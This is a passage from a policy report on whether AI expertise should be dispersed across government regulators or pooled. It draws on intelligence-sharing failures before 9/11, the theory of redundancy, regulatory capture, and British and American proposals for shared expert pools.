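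The FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar that August, but staff at its headquarters told an experienced criminal investigator that he could not join the search. They believed that "the wall", the legal limits on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators, barred him. The Commission concluded that they had misunderstood the rules. Officials who are unsure whether they may share information often withhold it, even when the law allows them to share it.

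The FBI also failed to connect clues that its own agents had found. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters in a memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, FBI agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. The Minneapolis agents did not know about the Phoenix memo. The CIA's director heard about Moussaoui that month, but the Commission found no evidence that the FBI's acting director did. Merging agencies would not have solved this problem, since the agents in both cities already worked for the FBI.

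The 9/11 Commission compared the agencies to specialists in a hospital who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no doctor in charge of the patient. It accepted that nobody could know whether sharing information better would have stopped the plot, because the attackers might have changed their plans. Hindsight makes the clues look more obvious than they were. Large inquiries tend to follow disasters, and nobody studies the plots that scattered agencies stopped as thoroughly, so the attacks are good evidence that fragmentation can hide a threat but of little use for estimating how often it does.

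### Did sharing improve?

In 2004 Congress created a director of national intelligence to oversee the intelligence agencies. It also gave a firm legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies work together and can search many of the agencies' databases.

A failed attack in 2009 tested the new arrangement. That November, the father of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab told American diplomats in Nigeria that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists in Yemen. Intelligence agencies also had reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was working with a Nigerian. On Christmas Day, Abdulmutallab boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear, which failed to explode properly. A White House review found that analysts at the CIA and the new centre had access to the information they needed but had not put it together.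 Somebody had also misspelled Abdulmutallab's name in a search, so officials did not realise at first that he had a valid American visa.

The information did reach the right offices, so the agencies had made progress since 2001. It was harder to notice that a few reports among thousands belonged together. GAO put the sharing of information about terrorism on its list of high-risk government problems in 2005 and removed it in 2017. GAO judged the agencies partly on whether they had committed leaders, enough resources and a way to track their progress, so its decision is better evidence of working procedures than of attacks prevented.

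The intelligence reforms now face cuts too. In July 2026 the acting director of national intelligence announced a 30 per cent reduction in the staff of his office, which includes the counterterrorism centre (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). He did not disclose how many people the latest round of dismissals affected. The Senate was about to vote on Jay Clayton as his successor, and Clayton now runs both the smaller office and the Super Intelligence Force.

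### How far the precedents apply to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that agencies can know about a risk and still fail to act on it. The savings-bank supervisor had its 500 findings, and the Oversight Council had discussed interest rates at 12 meetings. A council of AI regulators could also discover that banks, hospitals and power companies depend on one model, and then merely recommend that everyone monitor it. Its recommendations would be more likely to lead to action if each named a responsible agency and a deadline, which needs no new law.

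Financial supervisors could already demand data from the companies they oversaw, a power that AI regulators often lack. In *Financial Regulatory Agencies*, Phillips and Conner list 11 existing legal powers that US financial regulators could use to address AI in finance. Outside the EU, by contrast, the main AI testing units rely on agreements with developers to get models to test. An AI research office like the Treasury's would therefore have little to analyse unless a law also gave it the right to collect data.

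Financial supervisors also shared a body of theory. Economists had studied bank runs and excessive borrowing for generations, so supervisors broadly agreed that they should measure a bank's capital and how quickly it could raise cash. They could also measure losses in a common unit, money. If ten banks each stand to lose $2 billion when AIG fails, a supervisor can add up the losses. Nobody has an equivalent unit for ten hospitals' dependence on a language model, and the Financial Stability Board could find no direct measure of AI-driven correlations even within finance. Yet good theory did not prevent the 2008 crisis, so AI regulators should not expect better measures alone to protect them.

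The intelligence case is the closer parallel when it comes to secrecy. The NSA's tests of frontier models are secret, and a hospital regulator may have no staff with clearance to read the results. Officials could also repeat the FBI's mistake about the wall if nobody tells them clearly which findings they may pass on. But the CIA and the FBI had gathered the crucial clues themselves, while the best records of the Hugging Face break-in belonged to private companies. An AI version of the counterterrorism centre would need reports from those companies as well as from other agencies.

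AI regulators can try to reproduce a reported problem, whereas the intelligence analysts of 2001 could not rerun al-Mihdhar's journey to see where it led. If a hospital complains that a model leaves allergies out of patients' notes, a tester can run similar notes through the same version of the model hundreds of times and measure how often it omits allergies. A single odd report can become solid evidence within a day, but only if it reaches someone who can run the test.

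## When is it better to leave expertise dispersed?

A government that moved all its AI specialists into one office could combine their findings more easily, but its hospital inspectors and bank supervisors would lose the colleagues who understood the technology. Defenders of dispersal also argue that experts in separate agencies catch one another's mistakes, and that a single office is easier to capture or close.

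### What regulators and industry asked for

At the Joint Committee on Human Rights' hearing in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti said that AI, like medicines, can do enormous good and a lot of damage, and that no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom replied that the right approach depended on what kind of technology AI was. Governments usually leave general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, to the regulators of the sectors where they matter most, but AI may need something more specific if it is more like a drug. Breeze did not choose between these views, but said Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC said AI "is not one thing", and that the government should first give existing regulators enough money, including money for working together.

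Computer Weekly reported that the regulators favoured a coordinating body over a single super-regulator. They were more cautious in the transcript published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, where Breeze and Stephenson both called the question a live debate and William Malcolm of the ICO did not address it. The regulators are also not neutral, because a new regulator might take over some of their powers and funding.

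An industry witness in Canada was firmer, telling legislators that one organisation would find it very difficult to understand how to reduce risk in finance or health care, and urging the government to consider leaving AI in those sectors to their own regulators (openparliament.ca). In *AI & Human Rights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) raise a similar objection to the single British regulator that the committee later proposed.

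### Judging a result and producing it

The witnesses are right that the same test result can mean different things in different sectors. Suppose two AI tools each examine 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real problems. Each tool finds 95 of them and raises 990 false alarms. If one tool screens for cancer, doctors may accept this, because most of the 990 patients need only a second scan. If the other looks for fraud and the bank freezes every account it flags, 990 innocent customers lose access to the money in those accounts, and some may be unable to pay their rent. The EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems, and deciding what is appropriate requires knowledge of the sector.

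Sector knowledge also helps in choosing what to test. An expert in the software who knew nothing about the Irish land border would probably have missed the child-benefit errors that Stephenson described.

But a bank supervisor can judge the 990 false alarms without having run the test, and the methods for getting past a model's safeguards are much the same whether a bank or a hospital uses the model. The argument supports keeping people in each agency who can ask for the right test and understand the results, but it does not show that every agency needs its own team to attack frontier models.

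### Why an agency might want its own testers

Experts who work beside enforcement staff can shape an investigation from the start, as the data scientists in the New York attorney general's office do. A separate testing unit may never be consulted. But being close to the decision-makers isn't always enough. CAISI had little say over the export controls on Anthropic's models, even though it belonged to the department that imposed them.

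Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, study when armed services should have their own specialists. Each American service runs its own motor pool, but all of them get satellite images from one central agency. Blanken and Lepore explain the difference by the cost of repeatedly negotiating with an outside supplier. If each request costs *t* and a service expects to make *k* of them, it should have its own unit when *k* × *t* exceeds the cost of that unit.

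Suppose a regulator loses £20,000 in staff time and delay whenever it asks another body for a test, and its own testing team would cost £1 million a year. The team saves money only if the regulator needs more than 50 tests a year. A financial regulator that checks loan-scoring tools every week might reach that number, but a small regulator probably would not.

Reliability matters as well as cost. The US Marine Corps has about 20 squadrons of attack aircraft, although the Air Force could in principle support its troops. Marines felt that the other services had not put them first in the Second World War and the Korean War. Ofcom and the ICO could have a similar problem with AISI, which may be busy with a new frontier model when they need help and has no duty to put their request first. If they had a legal right to a test by a fixed date, they would have less reason to build their own laboratories.

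### Landau's defence of duplication

The best-known theoretical defence of overlapping agencies is "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap", a 1969 article by the American political scientist Martin Landau. It opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are full of redundancy, meaning spare or overlapping parts.

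Administrators often saw duplication as waste, and their ideal organisation gave each task to exactly one unit. Landau objected that every unit then has to work perfectly. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives the example of a process with 100 essential steps. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, the whole process succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time. Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that enough unreliable parts can form a reliable whole. Each extra part adds a fixed amount to the cost but multiplies the reliability.

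Suppose an agency that reviews AI systems misses 20 per cent of dangerous faults. If a second agency is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. A third such agency would reduce this to 0.8 per cent.

Blanken and Lepore give a rule for when a second attempt is worth its cost, *C*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and success is worth *V*, the second adds value only when the first fails and the second succeeds, so it pays if

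(1 − *p*)*pV* > *C*.

If catching a fault prevents £50 million of damage and each reviewer independently catches 80 per cent of faults, a second reviewer saves on average 0.2 × 0.8 × £50 million, or £8 million, per faulty system. If one system in ten has such a fault, a second review is worth up to £800,000 per system. That would justify duplicate reviews of a model used in hundreds of hospitals, but not of a tool that sorts a regulator's post, where a fault would do much less damage.

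A second reviewer also helps officials who cannot judge technical work. When the US Navy wanted a small one-megaton warhead for its Polaris missile, scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory said nobody could build one. As Edward Teller remembered it, he replied that the rival laboratory at Livermore could do it in five years. The Navy tested the missile successfully in 1962. Similarly, if two reports on an AI model conflicted, a minister with no technical training could tell that at least one was wrong. But agreement would be less reassuring than a successful test, since both reviewers could have missed the same flaw.

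### When reviewers miss the same faults

Landau's arithmetic works only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If two agencies rely on the developer's own test results, they may both miss the same 20 per cent of faults, in which case the second review catches no additional faults.

In practice, reviewers may share some of their evidence. Suppose that every agency uses the developer's results, that 10 per cent of faults leave no trace in them, and that each agency independently misses one in nine of the remaining faults. Each agency still misses 20 per cent of all faults.

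| Number of reviewers | Faults all miss: separate evidence | Faults all miss: partly shared evidence | Faults all miss: same evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

When reviewers share some of their evidence, a third reviewer hardly helps and a hundredth would be useless. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, states the general rule that extra backups cannot reduce the risk of failure below the risk of an event that disables them all.

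Airliners, Landau's example, show how easily engineers can overlook such an event. The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, with separate pumps and differently designed power sources. Aviation experts thought the three could not all fail together. In 1989, fragments of a broken engine disabled all three in one aircraft. Downer (2009), in *When failure is an option*, argues that the way aviation regulators reason about redundancy leads them to predict imperfectly how well it will work.

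Separate reviewers of an AI model can make the same mistake for many reasons. They may use the same public test questions or hire the same contractor. A developer could also give both CAISI and AISI a version of a model that differs from the one it later sells. Even reviewers who never communicate can make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, as the independent programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

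Reviewers who use different methods offer better protection than reviewers who all use the same one. Blanken and Lepore describe a campaign against enemy tanks in which winter storms ground aircraft and spring mud stops the army's own vehicles. Having both aircraft and vehicles is safer than having twice as many of either. Similarly, a laboratory that tests a model and an inspector who compares its summaries with patients' notes are less likely to miss the same fault than two laboratories running the same test. This argument supports having sector experts more than it supports having several copies of CAISI.

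Agencies may also make less effort when they know that another agency is checking. If two reviewers each relax and catch half of all faults, independently of each other, together they catch 75 per cent, fewer than one careful reviewer who catches 80 per cent. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticises earlier work for treating agencies' behaviour as fixed and so leaving out problems of this kind. A government could check for reduced effort by planting known faults in a test system and recording which agencies find them.

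### Capture and political control

Joanna Bryson, co-author of the 2016 essay that called some dispersion desirable, worries about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In April 2026 notes on international AI governance, she writes that "concentrating power simplifies regulatory capture" and that differences between regulators can be useful. She would let the United Nations spread good practice but never act as a central enforcer. Her argument applies less well within one country, because most US agencies ultimately answer to the same president, while France can ignore an order from Washington. Bryson also accepts cooperation between countries, so her notes do not contradict her earlier proposal for an agency to coordinate AI policy.

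The Center for Progressive Reform's *How to improve allocations of regulatory authority* makes a similar argument about federal and state governments. It argues that overlapping powers reduce the risks of capture and weak regulation, though they can cost companies and officials more. Its example is California, which Congress allowed to set its own standards for car exhausts in case the federal ones were too weak. But a backup regulator offers little protection if the body it is meant to check can overrule it. California needed approval from the federal Environmental Protection Agency, and the federal government later revoked it.

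The White House could stop CAISI's publications with one instruction, which shows how exposed a small central unit can be. If the bank supervisors and the FDA had employed similar testers, some of that work might have continued in public. But the president could have instructed them too. Trump's order to write "super intelligence" changed the names of offices in several departments at once. The Regulatory Review points out that coordination between agencies can sometimes increase a president's control over them, so links that help experts share findings may also help the White House restrict them. State attorneys general are more independent of Washington, though few have technical staff.

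Whether dispersal prevents capture also depends on how a government divides the work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks could choose a lenient supervisor. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* attributes this to each supervisor's exclusive authority over its own banks, not to the excessive overlap that policymakers blamed. If the supervisors' powers had overlapped more, a bank could not have avoided a strict supervisor by choosing a lenient one, so the banks' behavior is not necessarily an argument for merging supervisors.

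The same could happen with AI. The maker of a hospital tool may avoid FDA review by presenting it as office software. If a health-service regulator could also examine the tool, the label would matter less.

### The price of competing regulators

Overlap between agencies can be expensive for companies. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova searched the Federal Register, the US government's official daily publication, for issues that several agencies oversee. They call this overlap "regulatory fragmentation". It differs from fragmentation as used here, because agencies that oversee the same issue may share everything they know. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Rethinking regulatory fragmentation* (2025), such overlap raises companies' costs and lowers their productivity, profits and growth. It also discourages new companies and makes small ones more likely to leave an industry.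 Inconsistent demands do more damage than duplicated ones, so two agencies that test the same model against the same standard should cost companies less than two with conflicting standards. The abstract does not cover any harm that the second agency prevents.

South Korea has seen both the drawbacks and the benefits of dispersed expertise. By 2025 its science ministry, data-protection commission, competition authority and communications commission had all claimed some responsibility for AI. Their rivalry produced useful work. The competition authority studied the generative AI market, the communications commission published guidelines for protecting users of generative AI, and the data-protection commission investigated the Chinese service DeepSeek and recommended more transparency.

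Rivalry between government agencies had already harmed companies in other Korean industries. In shipping and telecommunications, the competition authority pursued companies as cartels over conduct that involved guidance from other ministries, so one part of the government could punish a company for following another's advice. In September 2023 the ministries agreed on a Digital Bill of Rights with five common principles, but it is not legally binding.

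Korea's science ministry both promotes and regulates AI, and it has since used detailed rules to make the country's AI law less focused on safety. If it had been the only regulator, an investigation like the one into DeepSeek might have been less likely, though nobody can observe what would have happened.

Merging agencies would not remove every conflict either. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, examine how US agencies with overlapping powers can work together. They expect mergers to recreate the same coordination problems inside larger bureaucracies, according to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship. They argue that coordination can reduce conflicting policies while keeping the benefits of competition. The scholars quoted in Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* (2018) warn against coordinating too soon, because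 conflict can be useful when agencies bring different expertise and information to a decision. This is a reason for AI reviewers to write down their findings separately before they meet.

Coordination also gets harder as more agencies join. Breeze told Parliament that four members was about right for the DRCF, partly for this reason. Four regulators form six pairs that may need to talk to each other, while the 13 British regulators with powers over AI form 78.

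### Conditions for keeping experts apart

Dispersal works best for questions that arise often and depend on knowledge of one sector, such as whether a hospital can tolerate a tool's false alarms. The experts need evidence from inspections or complaints as well as what the developer gives them. Their agencies' powers should overlap enough that a company cannot pick the weakest regulator, but their rules should not conflict. The agencies also need a regular way to compare findings, and someone must have a duty to act on them.

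Dispersing expertise works badly when there are too few specialists for any agency to form a complete team, or when every agency relies on the same developer's tests. It also makes dependencies shared across sectors hard to find, because no sector regulator can see them from its own files.

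## Can existing regulators share one pool of experts?

A regulator too small to justify its own AI testers could share a pool of engineers with other regulators. Each would keep its own powers and inspectors.

To find systemic risk, a shared pool of experts needs someone whose job is to compare what the experts learn in different sectors. If the pool only lends testers to regulators that ask for them, each regulator gets help with its own questions, and nobody may notice that banks, hospitals and power companies all depend on the same model.

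### The Turing Institute's hub

British regulators already met in several forums when the Alan Turing Institute interviewed them for its 2022 study. The institute found that these forums met only some of the regulators' needs, left out many of them and lacked secure funding. It proposed a new AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, which would:

- bring regulators together to work on AI problems they share;
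- keep up with how regulated companies use AI;
- map risks, look for gaps between regulators' powers and watch for new dangers;
- suggest new ways to regulate;
- build AI tools for regulators to share;
- train regulators' staff;
- help regulators share people and equipment;
- give companies and the public one place to talk to regulators.

The third task matters most for systemic risk, because it would have made someone responsible for looking between sectors. But membership was to be voluntary, so the hub could have mapped only what regulators chose to tell it. The institute wanted regulators to have strong incentives to join, and it wanted small regulators to be able to use the hub's resources as easily as large ones. The hub would have needed some government funding and some of the regulators' own resources.

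The institute also wanted a politically independent host with recognised expertise in AI. Regulators might tell a neutral host about weaknesses they would hide from the ministry that sets their budget. But even an independent host can come under pressure to change its priorities. In 2025 the government challenged the Turing Institute itself to do more on defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", according to its accounts (Alan Turing Institute, 2025). If the institute had hosted the hub, the regulators of banks and hospitals might have had to compete with the armed forces for the same specialists.

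### What the British government did instead

The government used the research but did not set up the hub. It cited the study in its 2023 white paper on AI regulation, according to Thomas and Krook's *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean*, and the institute began turning the study into a tool for regulators to assess their own readiness.

In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published in February 2024, the UK government gave much of the hub's intended work to others. Regulators were to build tools with the £10 million fund announced that month. A steering committee of officials and key regulators would handle coordination, and the DRCF would advise companies. For sharing people, the government pointed to existing secondment schemes, in which staff work temporarily for another organisation.

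The science ministry took on the search for risks between sectors, which sector regulators cannot do from their own files. It had recruited a team of data scientists, engineers, economists and lawyers to monitor AI risks across the economy, including any that "fall across or in between the remits of regulators". The team was to keep a register of these risks for every regulator and department to use. But the government chose not to put new legal duties on regulators, so the team depended on their cooperation, as the hub would have.

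Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities* (2024) reports that the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had just criticised the government for being "too slow" to equip regulators and called for faster funding for central support teams. The government planned to consult on the risk register later in 2024, but it lost office that July, and the ministry no longer exists. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights still found gaps between the rules for different sectors.

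More recent funding has emphasised innovation. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* announced £2.7 million to improve regulators' AI skills, to help them simplify regulation and get new products to market sooner. The Regulatory Innovation Office, a government body that helps new technologies through regulation, runs an AI Capability Fund for "pro-innovation regulators". In September 2025 the fund gave the DRCF £800,000 for an online library of digital rules (DRCF, 2025). A regulator that learns to approve AI products faster will pick up some of the skills it needs to investigate their failures, but it will not necessarily learn how many other sectors use the same model.

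The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s legislative strategy for AI right*, a joint paper by researchers, companies and campaigners, later argued that existing regulators needed much more money and expertise and that "some shared regulatory capacity may be needed". Helen Margetts, who worked on both that paper and the 2022 study, again called for common capacity in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*.

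### The DRCF and its advice service

The DRCF is the nearest thing Britain has to a working pool of experts. It began as a voluntary forum in 2020 and now brings together the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the ICO and Ofcom. It has a small core team, but most of its experts are still employed by their own regulator and work together on particular projects. The four chief executives agree a plan each year. The forum has no legal powers and cannot direct its members.

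The DRCF's members split its budget equally. The ICO's share for 2022–23 was £81,754, and it also lent three members of staff, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. The four members' shares would total about £327,000, enough to pay for little more than one specialist at IFP's estimate of American costs. The forum therefore depends on staff lent by its members. The DRCF reported that 208 staff from the regulators took part in 15 projects in 2023–24, though many presumably worked on them only part-time.

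This way of working fits evidence from psychology that people who already know each other are better at pooling scattered facts. But the regulators of medicines, energy and transport are not members of the DRCF. It holds a quarterly meeting for other regulators, and 11 of them attended in 2023–24.

From April 2024 the forum ran a year-long trial of an AI and Digital Hub, paid for by the government. Companies could get free, informal advice about a new product if it raised questions for at least two of the four regulators. The results are in the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025):

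| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Applications | 30 |
| Companies that received a full answer | 9 |
| Companies that received partial help | 11 |
| Target time for an answer | 8 weeks |
| Actual time for a full answer | 93 to 169 days (13 to 24 weeks) |
| Total cost, including set-up | £1,269,248 |

That is about £63,000 per company helped, although the total includes marketing and a website that a permanent service would not have to pay for again. The hub's eight published case studies may also have helped companies that never applied.

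Every regulator involved in an answer had to approve it, and the four had different approval procedures and views on how much legal risk to take. Some companies were also slow to arrange meetings or did not know the rules well enough to ask a clear question. The regulators got faster once they began showing each other early drafts, which revealed disagreements sooner. An independent evaluation praised how they ran the project and recommended a modest expansion. The DRCF has since started a Thematic Innovation Hub, which deals with one subject at a time, beginning with AI agents.

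The trial was a service for innovators, so it would be unfair to criticize it for not finding systemic risks. Companies chose the questions, and a company asks about its own product, not about how many rivals rely on the same model. A hospital tool that concerned only the ICO and the medicines regulator did not qualify for the trial.

The delays are still a concern, because these four regulators needed at least three months to agree on a text even after years of working together. But much of their caution came from giving advice that a company might act on. A regulator doesn't need an agreed text to warn another about a faulty model, so regulators could send warnings much faster if they decide beforehand that these don't need everybody's approval.

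In 2026–27, the forum plans to watch for new technologies, study what consumers think about AI risks and review the rules for managing those risks. It will also coordinate its members' research through a new Research Lab (DRCF, 2026). The lab could map which AI models are used in more than one of the four regulators' industries, but it is not required to.

### American plans for shared expertise

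In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, recommended that the US government strengthen its ability to handle AI risks across sectors. The NTIA left open whether an existing agency or a new one should do the work. It suggested three national registries, for high-risk uses of AI, harmful incidents and AI audits. The same staff could also evaluate or certify systems where necessary.

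A registry of high-risk uses could give testing units data on who uses which model, the part of technical expertise they most often lack. If each entry named the underlying model, an official could list the affected sectors within minutes of a failure. The registry would miss uses that did not count as high-risk, which might include a tool that summarises patients' notes. It would also need a law to make companies register. The NTIA separately recommended that agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI, using new legal powers if necessary, according to Wiley Connect's *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*.

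The administration that received this advice left office ten months later. The current administration has focused on testing for national security. Federal agencies publish lists of AI uses, but these cover the government's own systems, not those of banks and hospitals.

Sitaraman and Eyre, of Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, had made a more detailed proposal in 2023. They thought the government had capable people but far too few of them, in offices that did not always coordinate. The three best-known units that lent technologists to agencies (the US Digital Service, 18F and the Presidential Innovation Fellows) had about 400 people in total, and not all of them knew AI. Even these units had become fragmented. In 2021, GAO found that the Digital Service and 18F had issued guidance on the same topics without an established way of coordinating it.

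Sitaraman and Eyre proposed two remedies:

- **A US AI Service.** The president would create it by executive order, inside the White House budget office. Its specialists, most of them hired for up to four years, would help civilian agencies use AI and explain the technology to regulators.
- **A US Technology Administration.** Congress would bring the AI Service and the older units together in one agency, under a head whom the Senate had confirmed. Staff could move between units and build a career there.

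The draft order would allow the AI Service to give regulators only neutral technical guidance, and only when they asked for it. This limit is meant to stop specialists who recently left industry from steering policy. Read strictly, though, it might also stop a specialist who had found a flaw at one agency from warning another that had not asked. The hospital inspector who blames the staff for missing allergies, for example, would have had no reason to call the service.

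They also addressed the objection that a single agency is easier for industry to capture. They argued that scattered expertise may be just as easy to capture, because Congress and the press find it harder to watch many small offices. Bryson drew the opposite conclusion about concentrated power. Both dangers are real, and which is greater probably depends on how much of the agency's work outsiders can see.

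Most of the units this plan would have built on have closed or changed. In January 2025 President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for his campaign to cut government spending. The government closed 18F soon afterwards. Sitaraman and Eyre had chosen an executive order for the AI Service because a president could act without waiting for Congress, but a later president could undo the order just as quickly. A law would protect the service better, though not completely. Congress created the Office of Financial Research by law, and the office has still lost about half its staff.

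Tech Force, the newer scheme, adds technologists but does not pool them, because each works for one agency, which has to fund the position. The TRAINS taskforce is closer to a pool because its members lend specialists for joint tests, but it works mainly on national security.

Three of the British and American designs include a search across sectors. Each body's powers, or lack of them, largely determine who would hold the data.

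| Design | Who employs the experts | Who can call on them | Who pays | Who holds the data | Search across sectors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turing hub (proposed 2022) | The host, with help from regulators' staff | Regulators that join | Government, with resources from regulators | Regulators, which share what they choose | Yes |
| British ministry's risk team (2024) | The ministry | Government and regulators | Government | Regulators; the team keeps a list of risks | Yes |
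| DRCF (since 2020) | Mostly its four members | Its members | Members equally; government for some projects | Each member | No duty |
| NTIA's cross-sector capacity (proposed 2024) | Left open | Sector regulators | Federal government | National registries | Yes, for high-risk uses |
| US AI Service (proposed 2023) | White House budget office | Civilian agencies that ask | Central funds | Each agency | No duty |
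| US Technology Administration (proposed 2023) | A new agency | Federal agencies | Congress | Each agency | Only for the government's own technology |

### Secondments, sandboxes and expert panels

Regulators would still have to recruit experts for a shared pool, and most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. *Bridging the Expertise Gap* (von Knebel) compares several ways for regulators to learn from outsiders and the risk of capture in each. Capture can happen through money and job offers, but officials may also come to identify with industry, or depend so heavily on companies for information that they cannot check what they are told.

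Secondments bring in people with recent experience, but a secondee may go easy on a past or future employer. The research von Knebel cites on this is mixed. Some studies found that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which suggests that leniency is not the best way to get a job. Other evidence shows that commissioners who later joined industry became friendlier to it in their last year in office. Both findings could be right if officials build a reputation for toughness first and soften only when they expect an industry job soon.

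Governments can make officials wait before they join a company they regulated, although this puts off some good candidates. They can also keep secondees away from their former employer's products, but if a frontier AI regulator mainly needs to test the models of three companies, a secondee from one of them cannot do a third of the work.

Secondees from another agency or a university raise fewer of these concerns, but the lender temporarily loses a scarce specialist. Short postings are also wasteful. 18F at first hired most of its staff for no more than four years. By 2019 the constant turnover had become so expensive that it began offering terms of up to eight years, and within two years 40 per cent of its staff had joined on those longer terms.

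A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company offers a new product to real customers while the regulator relaxes some rules. The Financial Conduct Authority pioneered the method in 2016, and regulators of medicines, vehicles and energy have since used it. Officials can see how people use a product, which a laboratory test would not show. However, a sandbox programme can cost more than £100,000, and it exposes customers to products that may not work. Companies in the sandbox also get attention that their competitors do not, and they get to know the officials who will later judge them.

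Sandboxes are also poorly suited to finding systemic risk. A trial with a few hundred customers of one bank can succeed without showing what would happen if every bank used the product. If a bank and a hospital tested products built on the same model in two different sandboxes, somebody would have to compare the results to notice the connection.

Expert panels are cheaper and quicker to set up. A panel can include computer scientists, lawyers and doctors, whom a small regulator could never employ together, and it can warn of problems early. But officials may ignore its advice, and whoever picks the members strongly influences that advice. The EU's expert group on AI ethics, which advised the Commission before the AI Act, had only four ethicists among its 52 members. One participant complained of its "extreme industrial weight". The group dropped proposed absolute limits on autonomous weapons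 and the surveillance of citizens. The scientific panel under the AI Act is better protected, since its members must be independent and can formally alert the AI Office to a risk.

Von Knebel recommends publishing the reasons for accepting or rejecting advice. Peru's communications and energy regulators already do this for public consultations by publishing a table of the comments they received and what they did about them. Outsiders could use a similar record to see whether a panel's warnings about AI had any effect.

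All three methods can leave a regulator more dependent on outsiders if its own staff learn nothing from them. The alternative for many agencies is to hire consultants, which has the same drawback. Sitaraman and Eyre point out that some big consulting firms are partners of the technology companies whose systems they would be judging. For example, McKinsey works with Google's cloud business and Deloitte with Amazon's. A public pool would have no such partnerships, but each regulator would still need a few staff of its own who can question the pool's experts and understand their answers.

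### Confidential files

An expert who works for both the bank supervisor and the hospital regulator could be the only person in government who knows that both sectors rely on the same model. But supervisors usually have to keep companies' information secret, so the expert may not be free to tell either agency.

Regulators could avoid some of this problem by sharing less information. For each model, a regulator could report the version and the number of essential services that depend on it, without naming any companies. If the bank supervisor reported 14 services for a model, the hospital regulator 31 and the energy regulator one, the pooled experts would know enough to start asking questions. This works less well in sectors with few companies, because if a single company runs the electricity grid, an entry of "one" would identify it.

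To protect its secrets, a developer may also refuse to show an unreleased model to a pool that serves 13 regulators. The pool could run the tests and give each regulator only the findings it needs, such as that the model drops the last paragraph of long documents.

Rules of this kind should be in place before an emergency, and staff should know them, because specialists who move between agencies work under several sets of rules and may misunderstand some of them.

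### Large and small regulators

Large and small regulators want different things from a shared pool. Ofcom, with around 60 experts in AI and machine learning, might need a rare specialist or an expensive machine. A regulator with no AI staff needs someone to tell it whether it has a problem.

A pool that handles requests in the order they arrive would probably favour large regulators. Five specialists who each work 200 days a year provide 1,000 days in total. If three large regulators submit well-prepared requests for 300 days each, only 100 days remain for all the others, whose requests will tend to arrive later and be vaguer. The pool could reserve a share of its time for small regulators. It could also send somebody to talk to them before they submit a request, as the DRCF's staff learned to do with companies that could not frame a clear question.

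Large regulators may have less reason to join because they would lend more experts than they borrowed, and a specialist on loan to the medicines regulator cannot help with an urgent case at their own agency. But large regulators also gain when a small one finds a fault in a model, because the companies they oversee may use the same model. This benefit is hard to predict, so it is easy to leave out of a budget.

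### Who would keep paying?

Voluntary funding can make a worthwhile pool collapse. Take a pool that costs £2 million a year and has ten members. Three large regulators each gain £500,000 worth of help from it, and seven small ones £100,000 each. The total benefit is £2.2 million, so the pool is worth having. If the members split the cost equally, each pays £200,000, which is twice what the small regulators get out of it, and they leave. The three large ones then have to pay about £667,000 each for £500,000 worth of help, so they leave too. (This assumes that the pool costs the same to run with fewer members, which is roughly true of a testing laboratory but less so of a training course.)

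If the members paid in proportion to what they gained, a large regulator would pay about £455,000 and a small one about £91,000, and all ten would gain more than they paid. The DRCF can split its costs equally because it has only four members, all of them fairly large, and a small budget. An equal split would be hard to extend to the EHRC, whose budget was frozen for more than a decade.

Charging for each job avoids this problem but creates others. 18F had to recover its costs from the agencies it helped, but in 2022 it earned $36.2 million and spent $37.4 million. GAO had earlier found that 18F lost money in three years out of four. Fees also discourage the agencies that are least sure what they need, since they would have to pay to find out.

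Under either system, no regulator is the obvious one to pay for the search for shared dependencies. A bank supervisor will pay to have a bank's loan tool tested, but it has little reason to pay to find out whether hospitals and power companies use the same model. A central grant could fund that search, while regulators paid for the individual tests they ordered. A small regulator could then run out of money for tests without stopping the pool's search for models shared across sectors.

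## Should a central AI body or a new regulator hold the expertise?

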